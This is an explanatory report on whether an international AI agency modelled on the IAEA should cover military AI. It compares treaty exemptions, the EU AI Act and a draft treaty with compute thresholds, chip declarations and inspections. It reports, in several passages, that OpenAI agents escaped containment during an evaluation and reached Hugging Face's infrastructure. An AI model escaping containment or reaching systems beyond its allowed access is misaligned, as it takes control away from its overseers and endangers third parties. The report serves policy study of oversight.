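# Military and National-Security AI under an International AI Agency

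## What it would mean for an agency to cover military AI

An international AI agency would be an intergovernmental body that sets rules for the most capable AI systems and checks whether states and companies follow them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had both proposed one by mid-2023. In June 2026, OpenAI called for an organisation through which states could act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

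The IAEA was founded in 1957 and grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and tries to prevent its military use. According to *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), the agency's inspectors visit power plants, research reactors and other civil facilities in states without nuclear weapons to check that no nuclear material has passed into a military program. This system of declarations, accounting and inspections is called safeguards. Safeguards do not cover the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom).

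An AI agency on the same plan would inspect companies but not the systems that armed forces and intelligence services build for themselves. That would be tolerable if all the dangerous systems were commercial. Otherwise, the agency would miss some of them, and its clean reports might give people false reassurance.

### What a charter has to settle

Any charter for such an agency must specify which activities its rules cover, what inspectors may see, and what happens after a breach. People who argue about "covering military AI" often have different parts of this list in mind. A government could accept that a limit on AI development binds its own defence laboratories and still refuse to admit foreign inspectors. It could also admit inspectors but prevent their findings from having any consequences.

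The agency's jurisdiction is the set of actors, activities and sites to which its rules apply. Governments left national defence outside the scope of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, as SecurityWeek noted. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and for most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect.

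States can also narrow an agency's jurisdiction through definitions, without writing any exemption. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. In 2025 they were still arguing over whether the talks covered all such weapons or only "lethal" ones. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal". Most other states wanted to drop it, partly because it might leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage property. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, attribute these disputes to each state's interest in a broad or a narrow instrument. The drafters of an AI agency's charter should expect similar disputes over "frontier", "military" and "training".

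Inspectors could have different levels of access. At the lowest level, a state gives them a list of its large computing sites. With more access, they might count chips, read electricity meters or examine the logs of a training run, and with the most access they would test the model itself. Verification is the means by which one party checks that another keeps the rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) calls for methods that are "trusted, visible, and confidential". These requirements are in tension even when the secrets are commercial. In a military laboratory, the evidence that would prove compliance may also show a rival what the system can do.

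Afina and Lewis doubt that IAEA-style inspections could work for AI. Nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whose distinctive signatures allow routine inspections to detect even tiny traces. AI is general-purpose software, and much of it is open for anyone to download. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, also cited the difficulty of controlling the technology's spread when he called an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely in a comment for Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). The argument is strong against any plan to track copies of a finished model but weaker against a plan to monitor a model's development, which Afina and Lewis acknowledge can require heavy investment and supercomputers.

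The IAEA cannot punish states for breaches. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) explains that the agency gathers evidence and can then report a state to the UN Security Council. The agency reported Iran after whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear program. Sanctions and then negotiations followed, leading to a deal under which Iran accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The deal took effect in 2016, and the United States left it in 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons works in a similar way, and in 2021 it suspended Syria's privileges for violating the chemical weapons treaty. Stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Syria had the support of Russia, a permanent member with a veto.

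This is an awkward precedent for military AI. The Council's five permanent members are the same five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, the two leading developers of AI. If an agency sent its findings to the Council, the states most likely to break the rules would be asked to vote against themselves.

### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, defines frontier models as highly capable models that could also have abilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Its examples include designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software and evading human control.

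Such a model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that developers produce by training. Computers feed the model a fragment of text, compare its prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. Developers then usually add further rounds in which the model attempts tasks and the computers reinforce whatever succeeded.

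Inference means running the finished model. A user sends a question, and the computers work out an answer without changing the model's parameters. One answer takes very little computation compared with training, but a popular model answers so many questions that inference fills large sites of its own. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, on a smaller collection of material, to give it a speciality or change how it behaves. An intelligence service might fine-tune a company's model on intercepted messages. Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and it usually takes a small fraction of the effort of the original training.

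The effort itself has a standard measure. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations for every parameter and every fragment of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments

Training a hypothetical but realistic model with one trillion parameters, all of them used for every fragment of text, on ten trillion fragments would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At the practical rate, the training would take some 4,750 years on one chip, or about 87 days on twenty thousand.

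Those chips would be housed in an AI data centre, a building or campus that holds thousands of chips on a very fast internal network, with the power and cooling to run them. If each chip in the example draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site needs 30 megawatts continuously for three months. Data centres are the part of AI that most resembles a nuclear plant, which is why some proposals that Wasil surveys would have an agency monitor advanced chips as the IAEA monitors uranium. But the chips look the same whether they are training a model that designs weapons or one that predicts the weather. Once training ends, the trained model can leave the building on a portable drive, so an inspector's best chance comes during training.

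### Three things called military AI

The phrase "military AI" covers at least three kinds of system, and they need very different things from an agency.

The most familiar military AI is in weapons and command systems, such as software that steers a drone, picks out targets in video or sorts radar tracks for a headquarters. Most of these systems are narrow, meaning they can do only the job they were built for. States already discuss lethal autonomous weapons in a group of governmental experts, which has worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2017 and whose mandate runs out at the end of 2026. The discussion there is largely about the laws of war and how much control a human must keep.

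Armed forces and intelligence services also use commercial frontier models. A company trains the model for all its customers, so the training may be entirely civilian. A ministry then buys access, perhaps has the model fine-tuned on secret data, and runs it on a closed network, where all of its use may be classified.

The last kind is a frontier model that a government or its contractor trains in a classified program. The the program's existence, its location or the model's abilities may all be legally secret. Such a model fits poorly into current diplomacy, which handles military uses of AI separately from the risks of civilian AI. Bruun and colleagues divide their survey of 2025 the same way, and a general-purpose model from a defence laboratory belongs to neither part.

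Secret government models matter most to an agency whose purpose is to prevent catastrophe. None of the dangerous abilities on GovAI's list depends on who owns the computers. A model could design a chemical weapon whether a start-up or a signals intelligence agency trained it, and the intelligence agency has more reason to want that ability.

AI systems can also pose risks before they are released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists this with other incidents of the year and observes that all of them happened in testing, before the systems reached customers. Rules that apply only when a developer releases a product would have taken effect too late,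 and a secret government model may never be released as a product.

A defence laboratory might well keep its models on an isolated network, which could make it safer than a company in that respect. But OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, while staff in a classified program might break the law by disclosing a similar failure. Outsiders would then not learn about the failure or how to prevent another.

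When a military uses a commercial model, an agency could already do half its work at the company that developed it. Inspectors who had examined the training run and tested the model would know most of what the military was getting. They would not see later fine-tuning, any removal of safeguards, or how the military used the model. Those gaps are serious, but smaller than the gap left by a training run that no outsider has seen.

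Narrow weapons and command systems need such an agency least, though this is the most debatable part of the ranking. A faulty early-warning system could help to start a nuclear war, which would be as catastrophic as anything on GovAI's list. But the remedy is a rule about who decides, and writing that rule doesn't require counting chips. President Trump and President Xi reportedly agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but the only source for this is the US Treasury secretary, and no written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Such a promise would also be hard to verify, though it would require different evidence from a limit on training.

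All of this assumes that AI can cause a catastrophe. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of that, and worried that the fear was drawing attention away from harms already happening. The UN's scientific panel on AI has since described the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI escaped from a test, as "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control. The escape fell short of a catastrophe, so the assumption is still open to dispute, but it is harder to call merely hypothetical than it was in 2023.

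### Where matters stand

As of December 2026, no international agency has the power to inspect frontier AI, military or civilian. On 21 September, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint statement in which 22 leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The statement creates no agency and names no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). The United States and China were not among the original signatories. By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call (PYMNTS, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, with "independent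 and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

In July 2026, governments signed an agreement in Shanghai establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes as an independent intergovernmental organisation in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Twenty-nine states signed at first and the number later reached 38, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The tasks Klerk.ru lists are sharing experience and technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine, and they do not include inspection.

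Since there is no charter to interpret, the argument concerns what one should contain, and it has produced five main positions:

1. Exempt military AI openly, as the Council of Europe did, because states will not join an agency that reaches into their defences.
2. Cover every training run above a compute threshold, whoever runs it and for whatever use, which would extend to armed forces the kind of threshold that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes for a treaty.
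3. Build separate institutions, one for civilian AI and another for military AI, each with its own members, rules and secrets.
4. Let each state's own authority supervise its military AI, provided that an outside body certifies the supervision as meeting an agreed standard.
5. Expect no inspection of the major powers at all, a view close to that of Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, who told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and that the technology to verify a Chinese halt does not yet exist.

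## The case for exempting military AI

Supporters of a civilian-only agency would write a military exemption into its charter. They argue that states would join sooner and that military secrets would stay safe. They also expect the agency to cover most frontier AI anyway, because companies build it.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for such an agency. It defines civilian AI as everything except AI "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as military or intelligence work. The proposed International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies. It would agree minimum standards with national regulators, and each state would write them into its own law and police its own companies. The organization would then check that each state had passed the law and could enforce it.

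Certified states would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state and could also refuse to sell that state advanced chips. Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its aviation industry and publishes the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a country's oversight falls short, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

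Trager and colleagues sketch three licences that national regulators might issue. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and another to operate as a firm that trains such models. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third. Their operators would have to account for every such chip they bought, refuse unlicensed developers and report frontier training runs.

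### Why start with civilian AI

Companies lead AI development. In 2022 they produced the overwhelming majority of the most advanced models, and US firms invested about $47 billion in AI while the US government invested about $3 billion. These figures are old, and Trager and colleagues qualified their claim that companies lead with "at least for now". But the best-known frontier models of 2026 still come from companies, so a civilian agency would cover them.

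The second argument is that governments can agree faster if military AI is exempt. In late 1944, during a world war, fifty-two governments negotiated the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, in about a month. The treaty exempted their air forces, and they probably would not have agreed so fast on common rules for bombers. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for years. Trager and colleagues conclude that civilian rules should not wait for arms control, because it is too slow and fails too often.

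They also worry that an agency's staff might learn a company's secret algorithms and training methods, or that hackers might steal its files. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to pick up nuclear know-how. The plan therefore leaves company inspections to national regulators, who would act as a "firewall" between a developer and the international body. If foreign inspectors are too great a risk at a commercial laboratory, a government is unlikely to welcome them at a military one.

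Another reason for the exemption is that certification depends on trade, and an intelligence service does not export its secret models. Closing foreign markets to a country's AI products would therefore put little direct pressure on the service. Other states could withdraw the whole country's certificate over a military breach, but that would punish companies that may not have known about the program.

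Although Trager and colleagues would exempt military AI, they call its regulation urgent and want states to pursue it in parallel. In a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack explain that they exclude military and intelligence systems because they expect them to need a distinct approach. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, lists groundwork for governing military AI among the plan's advantages. Regulators could try out monitoring methods on companies first, and civilian safety standards might become the level that people expect of armed forces too.

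This hope has some support from the other side of the fence. Deborah Cheverton spent fifteen years at the UK Ministry of Defence and now writes for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, found that military exemptions are "porous" at best, because the same technology serves both markets. She identifies three ways in which civilian rules could affect defence:

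- They could change which products and skills the market offers. A ministry may be exempt from the rules on general-purpose models, but the company that sells to it is not.
- Courts could interpret civilian law in ways that limit what security services may do, in domestic counterterrorism for example, or that make them liable for harm.
- Compliance could raise the price of military systems or create security risks. A public register might leave out a military tool and still list the commercial model underneath it.

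Cheverton regards these effects mostly as drawbacks, and she wrote to persuade defence officials to take part in civilian rule-making. PrimerAI, an AI company, sponsored the paper. A supporter of exemption would welcome the first effect, since a safer commercial model makes for a safer military one. But Cheverton worked from the text of the rules and did not measure their effect on any military system. The influence of civilian rules also depends on the military buying from companies, and it gives an agency no information about what happens after the sale.

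Trager and colleagues argue for regulating civilian AI first. This is the weakest part of the case, because a treaty clause exempting military AI can easily outlast the reason for it. The Chicago Convention's exemption for state aircraft is still in force more than eighty years after the convention was signed.

### The exemptions that states have already written

The Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft, not to state aircraft, a category that covers aircraft in military, customs and police service. But it still imposes some duties. A state aircraft needs permission to fly over another country, and governments must have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their own state aircraft.

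The aviation system has worked well despite exempting military aircraft. Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for much of that improvement, but the figures suggest that civil aviation rules can succeed without covering air forces. This is less reassuring for AI, because a crash at an air base rarely harms airline passengers, whereas a military model that can design a chemical weapon poses the same danger the agency would exist to prevent.

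The European Union's AI Act has the most carefully worded exemption. Under the second paragraph of Article 2(3), in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as people sell, deploy or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Three details matter here:

- "Exclusively" keeps a model within the Act if its developer also sells it to the public.
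- The exemption applies to a system "with or without modification", so an army can use an ordinary commercial product without bringing that use under the Act.
- The type of organisation makes no difference. A private contractor can benefit from the exemption as fully as a ministry.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, the legislators reasoned that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. This is fair for a targeting system, because the laws of war apply to it. But those laws offer little guidance on how a government should train a general-purpose model or keep it contained.

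The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI treats armed forces and intelligence services differently. It does not cover national defence. A state also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The treaty gives no outside body the right to examine an intelligence service's models.

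The UN General Assembly limited its scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on AI governance to the non-military domain. Cheverton notes that two earlier General Assembly resolutions on AI also exclude military use. When the US ambassador introduced one of them, she suggested it might serve as a model for talks on military AI, though outside the Security Council.

Similar exemptions recur in the twenty jurisdictions that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers. The study left defence out of its count because governments often do not publish their military rules, and outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. The exemptions are therefore good evidence that states will sign agreements that exempt military AI, but they do not show that states regulate their own military AI well when exempt.

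### Four ways to draft an exemption

The drafters of a charter could define the exempt activity by who does it, why, where, or under what agreement.

An exemption by actor covers named bodies, such as the armed forces and intelligence services. It is easy to apply when those bodies do their own work, but harder when they use contractors. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI by who has authority over the building of a system, but elsewhere they distinguish civilian from military AI by the "application context of the technology". If a company develops a targeting model on its own initiative and then sells it to an army, the model is civilian by the first test and military by the second.

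An exemption by purpose, like the one in the AI Act, depends on intended use, so it handles contractors well. But a general-purpose model may have no single purpose during training, and an inspector can't determine intended use by examining a chip.

A facility exemption puts certain sites off limits to inspectors. This gives them a clear physical boundary, but they need to know which sites are exempt. If a state keeps an exempt site secret from the agency, inspectors who learn of an unknown data centre cannot tell whether it is exempt or illegal. A company might also rent space inside an exempt site for its commercial work.

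A contract exemption takes work outside the rules if a defence or intelligence body has ordered it. Auditors can check the contract's date, its two parties and its description of the work. But the state drafts the description, and a broad one could cover almost anything the company does. The rules would still apply to a government laboratory that works without a contract, so states would probably demand an actor exemption as well.

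### One model under each exemption

Suppose a company trains the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example in its own data centre. The training takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sixty times the licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest. The company sells the public access to the model. An intelligence service then hires the company to adapt the model to intercepted messages, and the company's engineers do this in a secret data centre. Afterwards, the service's own staff run the adapted model.

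| Step | Exemption by actor | By purpose | By facility | By contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company trains the model | In sight | In sight | In sight | In sight |
| Company sells it to the public | In sight | In sight | In sight | In sight |
| Company adapts it in the secret data centre | In sight on paper | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Intelligence service runs it | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost, if the contract covers operation |

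Under all four exemptions, the agency can monitor the model during training, because the company is private, plans to sell to everyone, uses its own building, and has not yet been hired by an intelligence service. Regulators can examine the training run, test the resulting model, and keep testing the public version once it is on sale.

The wording of the exemption matters for the adaptation. Under an actor exemption, the engineers still work for a company, which must still report to its regulator. National secrecy law would probably forbid the report, so the charter would have to settle which duty comes first. The service could also avoid this conflict by using its own staff. The test that Trager and colleagues use might exempt the adapted model anyway, because the engineers are working under the state's authority. The other three forms of exemption immediately hide the adaptation from the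 agency, though under a contract exemption it might still know that a contract exists.

The agency might well have missed this step even without an exemption. If the engineers train the model on ten billion fragments of text, the adaptation takes:

6 × 10¹² × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²² FLOP

That is about a seventeenth of the licensing threshold. At the same practical chip speed as before, a thousand chips would finish the training in about 42 hours. The data centre would be too small to need a licence, and so would the training run, unless the rules added the original run to the total. In this sequence the agency loses fairly little oversight from the exemption itself, because regulators have already tested the original model.

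The result changes if the service places its order before training begins. The company could then do all the training for the service alone, in the secret data centre. Under an exemption by purpose, facility or contract, the agency would never see the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. If the company later sold the model to the public, the rules would apply, but only after training was over. A civilian agency can observe military AI only while the military buys models that companies have trained for other customers. Strict rules for companies would give them and the military a reason to agree on an order before training and move the work into a classified program.

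### Who decides what is military

Critics of exemption mainly object that each state would decide for itself what to exempt. The security exceptions in international trade law, for example, let a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Trager and colleagues cite these exceptions as a way to help justify import bans on uncertified AI, but the same wording in an AI agency's charter would let a government exempt whatever it liked.

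Even a government acting in good faith would struggle to separate military from civilian AI. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group, found that drafts of the AI Act did not define "military purposes". ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* asks whether a face-recognition system has a military purpose when soldiers use it on a humanitarian mission. It also discusses Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli firm NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally a national-security tool, but police forces allegedly also used and abused it. ECNL concluded that nobody can define in advance a technology that will serve only national security.

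The AI Act's exemption also grew during drafting. The European Commission's draft exempted systems for military purposes. A later draft from the EU's member governments added national security, and the final version covers defence as well. Negotiators settled that version in the last stage of their talks, according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog. Its post *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exemption conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's highest court. In one of those rulings, which ECNL quotes, the court held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by claiming to protect national security. An international AI agency would have no court to rule on such claims unless its members agreed to create one.

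Supporters of exemption can reply that better drafting, starting with a narrow definition of what is exempt, would contain the problem. ECNL wanted to limit the AI Act's military exemption to operations by military forces under the EU's common foreign and security policy, and to test each national-security claim for necessity and proportionality. An AI agency's charter could similarly exempt weapons, command systems and the use of AI in operations, while still regulating the training of general-purpose models. This would close the largest gap in the example above, but it would also remove much of what persuaded the military powers to join.

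A duty to declare would be less demanding for states. Whenever a state used the exemption, it would have to tell the agency how many advanced chips it was taking out of the civilian system, but not where they were or what they were for. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization they propose could track who owns such chips, and they note that the records might help later efforts to regulate non-civilian AI. If a country has bought 500,000 chips and its licensed data centres account for 430,000, the government should declare 70,000 as exempt. If it declares only 20,000, the agency can ask about the other 50,000. The method would miss smuggled chips and any that the state made in secret. Some governments would also regard the total as secret, since it gives rivals an idea of a program's size.

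The charter could also put a time limit on each exemption, perhaps two years, after which the state would have to renew it or open its records. Frontier models become outdated quickly, so old training records may be less sensitive than new ones. They could still help other developers avoid repeating an accident, though too late to prevent the first one. But a determined government could keep renewing, and as long as it declared its chips and filed each renewal on time, it could run a very large secret program without breaking any rules.

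## The case for covering every large training run, whatever its purpose

Under purpose-blind jurisdiction, the agency's rules would apply to every training run above a compute threshold, whoever carried it out and whatever the model was for, so a defence ministry would face the same limits as a start-up. Because the charter would contain no exemptions based on purpose, a government could not stretch one to cover other training runs.

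Supporters of this approach argue that a model's dangerous abilities do not depend on who owns it. The owner's purpose does affect how likely anyone is to misuse the model, but the owner can change that purpose quickly, even long after training.

An inspector can also estimate a training run's compute without knowing what the model is for, because the estimate depends only on how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. The agency would therefore never have to decide what counts as a military purpose, which ECNL found unclear in drafts of the AI Act.

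Still, compute is only a rough guide to danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say they would rather limit models by their abilities. They chose compute because developers know roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities that early.

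### A draft treaty with no military exemption

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They wrote out a full treaty, article by article. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council, and a technical body would run the monitoring. The draft sets these limits on training:

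- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, must both approve it in writing.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take sixty times the permitted maximum. Trager and colleagues also set a threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would only require a licence to exceed it, while the MIRI draft would stop frontier training altogether, possibly for decades.

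Under Article IV of the draft, each state agrees "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from conducting them. The first commitment binds the government itself, including its armed forces and intelligence services. Under another clause, if a developer breaks the limits without authorisation, the other parties may assume that the aim was superintelligence, so a general who trained an oversized model for logistics could not use that purpose as a defence.

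Even this treaty permits some exceptions based on purpose. The technical body may allow larger runs for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Military AI is not among the examples. A defence ministry could ask for an exception anyway, but the United States and China could each veto it.

### Sixteen chips

The treaty would also require each state to declare, within 120 days, every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and the draft uses it as a unit, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all hobbyists would fall below the limit. The state would declare each cluster's location and the type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the declaration at least every 90 days.

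Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the training limits. Under assumptions that they call "realistic but optimistic", 16 H100s together perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about 2 years

The owner of an undeclared cluster would therefore need about a week to complete a training run large enough to require approval, but two years to complete one large enough to be banned.

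A government that meant to cheat would use more chips. At the same speed, about 390 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. At 1.5 kilowatts each, as in the earlier example, they would draw less than 600 kilowatts, which might not stand out on a large military base. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A secret cluster of 390 chips, just enough to break the ban within a month, falls between those last two figures, so agencies might miss it. The 20,000 chips that trained the trillion-parameter model would be much harder to hide.

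### What armed forces would have to show

Article VII requires continuous monitoring of every declared cluster, but its fifth paragraph makes a concession to armed forces. The technical body would vary its methods by site, depending on how likely the site was to run AI and how sensitive it was for national security. At a sensitive site, more of the monitoring might be automated, and foreign inspectors might see less of the building.

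In their commentary on this article, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI. They argue that someone must still check that no dangerous AI work is happening at these sites. They also concede that the treaty may lose support if other members see special treatment for these sites as unfair.

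The third paragraph of the same article limits this concession by requiring owners to switch off their chips if the technical body cannot be sure the chips comply with the rules. A defence ministry could therefore limit inspectors' access and keep its chips running only if instruments and cameras gave the technical body enough evidence. It is still an open technical question whether instruments can do this without exposing secrets.

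Article IV would be even harder for an intelligence service to accept. In the earlier example, the run that adapts a model to intercepted messages is too small to need a licence under the plan by Trager and colleagues, but the MIRI draft would cover it. At 6 × 10²² FLOP, the run would need approval, and the state would have to declare the thousand-chip data centre, which is about sixty times the declaration threshold.

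To get that approval, the service would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data, including the intercepted messages. Rules would restrict copying and disclosure, and inspectors could not take data out of the building. The commentary lists classified data among the things these rules protect. But while Article VII allows for "less extensive physical access", Article IV has no similar option for the data itself, and a service that refused to show its data could lose permission for the run. An American service that wanted to train a model on Chinese messages would also need a Chinese inspector's signature.

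Other countries would get a worse deal. A French defence laboratory would need approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, but France would have no seat on the first Executive Council and no matching power over American or Chinese laboratories. The council could admit more members only if both founders agreed.

Article X lets members request short-notice inspections of sites that a state has not declared, and it makes no exception for military bases. However, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own bases. States would also use satellites and other intelligence, and they would promise not to hide anything in ways that defeat this monitoring.

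Scher and colleagues accept that foreign intelligence may not reach work "conducted inside military facilities", and they hope that whistleblowers will fill the gap. The treaty would protect officials and contractors who reported a violation, cancel any non-disclosure agreement that prevented them from reporting it, and offer them asylum. These protections would matter to staff in a classified program, who might otherwise break the law by revealing an accident. They would help most in a country that kept its promises, since a government already hiding a forbidden training run would probably still prosecute anyone who exposed it.

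### How better methods erode the limit

A compute threshold becomes less effective as developers find more efficient ways to train. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty began.

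The limit on undeclared chips would weaken at the same rate. At the start, sixteen H100s would need two years for a 10²⁴ FLOP run. Three years later, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 27 days. To make training that model take two years again, the treaty would have to lower its limit from sixteen chips to less than one.

The true rate is uncertain, and thresholds would decay much faster at higher rates. The table compares the threefold rate with two higher rates chosen only for illustration.

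| Yearly gain in efficiency | Original compute that a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches after three years | Time for 16 H100s to match an original 10²⁴ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 27 days |
| 5 times | 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 days |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ FLOP | 18 hours |

These figures rest on the assumption that the gains are the same for small and large runs, which may be wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. Inspectors might have no warning of the next jump.

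Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly concludes that even a compute cap below what developers now commonly use would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

The MIRI draft has two remedies. The director-general could lower the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. States would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

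The research ban applies to governments too, but it would be hardest to enforce in a classified laboratory. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a new approach to AI unnoticed. A military laboratory that found a more efficient method would have good reason to keep it secret. The agency would still set its compute thresholds based on the methods it knew about, so the laboratory could train a dangerous model with an amount of compute that everyone else thought harmless. Secret research would therefore undermine rules that ignore a training run's purpose, because they depend on the same amount of compute producing roughly the same capability everywhere.

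### What a compute limit misses

Many AI weapons need very little training compute. A model that recognises vehicles in drone video can take far less than 10²² FLOP to train, so its developers could train it without telling anyone. This gap is serious for people who want to control autonomous weapons, but less so for an agency that exists to prevent disasters from general-purpose models.

Small amounts of fine-tuning would also fall outside the rules. A trillion-parameter model can train on about 1.7 billion fragments of text before the run reaches 10²² FLOP, by the rule of thumb given earlier. That is more text than in ten thousand ordinary books, and it may be enough to give the model a military speciality or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Article IV also has no rule for adding together several small runs on the same model, so a service might divide a large adaptation into pieces.

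The biggest gap is the use of models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. The treaty would let armed forces keep running these models. The technical body would monitor chips mainly to make sure nobody was training a new one. Scher and colleagues consider this much easier than checking what an existing model is doing.

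They defend this choice on the ground that the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to do much harm by speeding up the creation of superintelligence. They also warn that this defence will fail once developers have trained a model that can cause a catastrophe when someone runs it, because the rules must then cover its use as well as its training. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were running in an evaluation at the time. If states signed a treaty now, it would leave armed forces with stronger models than those the draft was written for.

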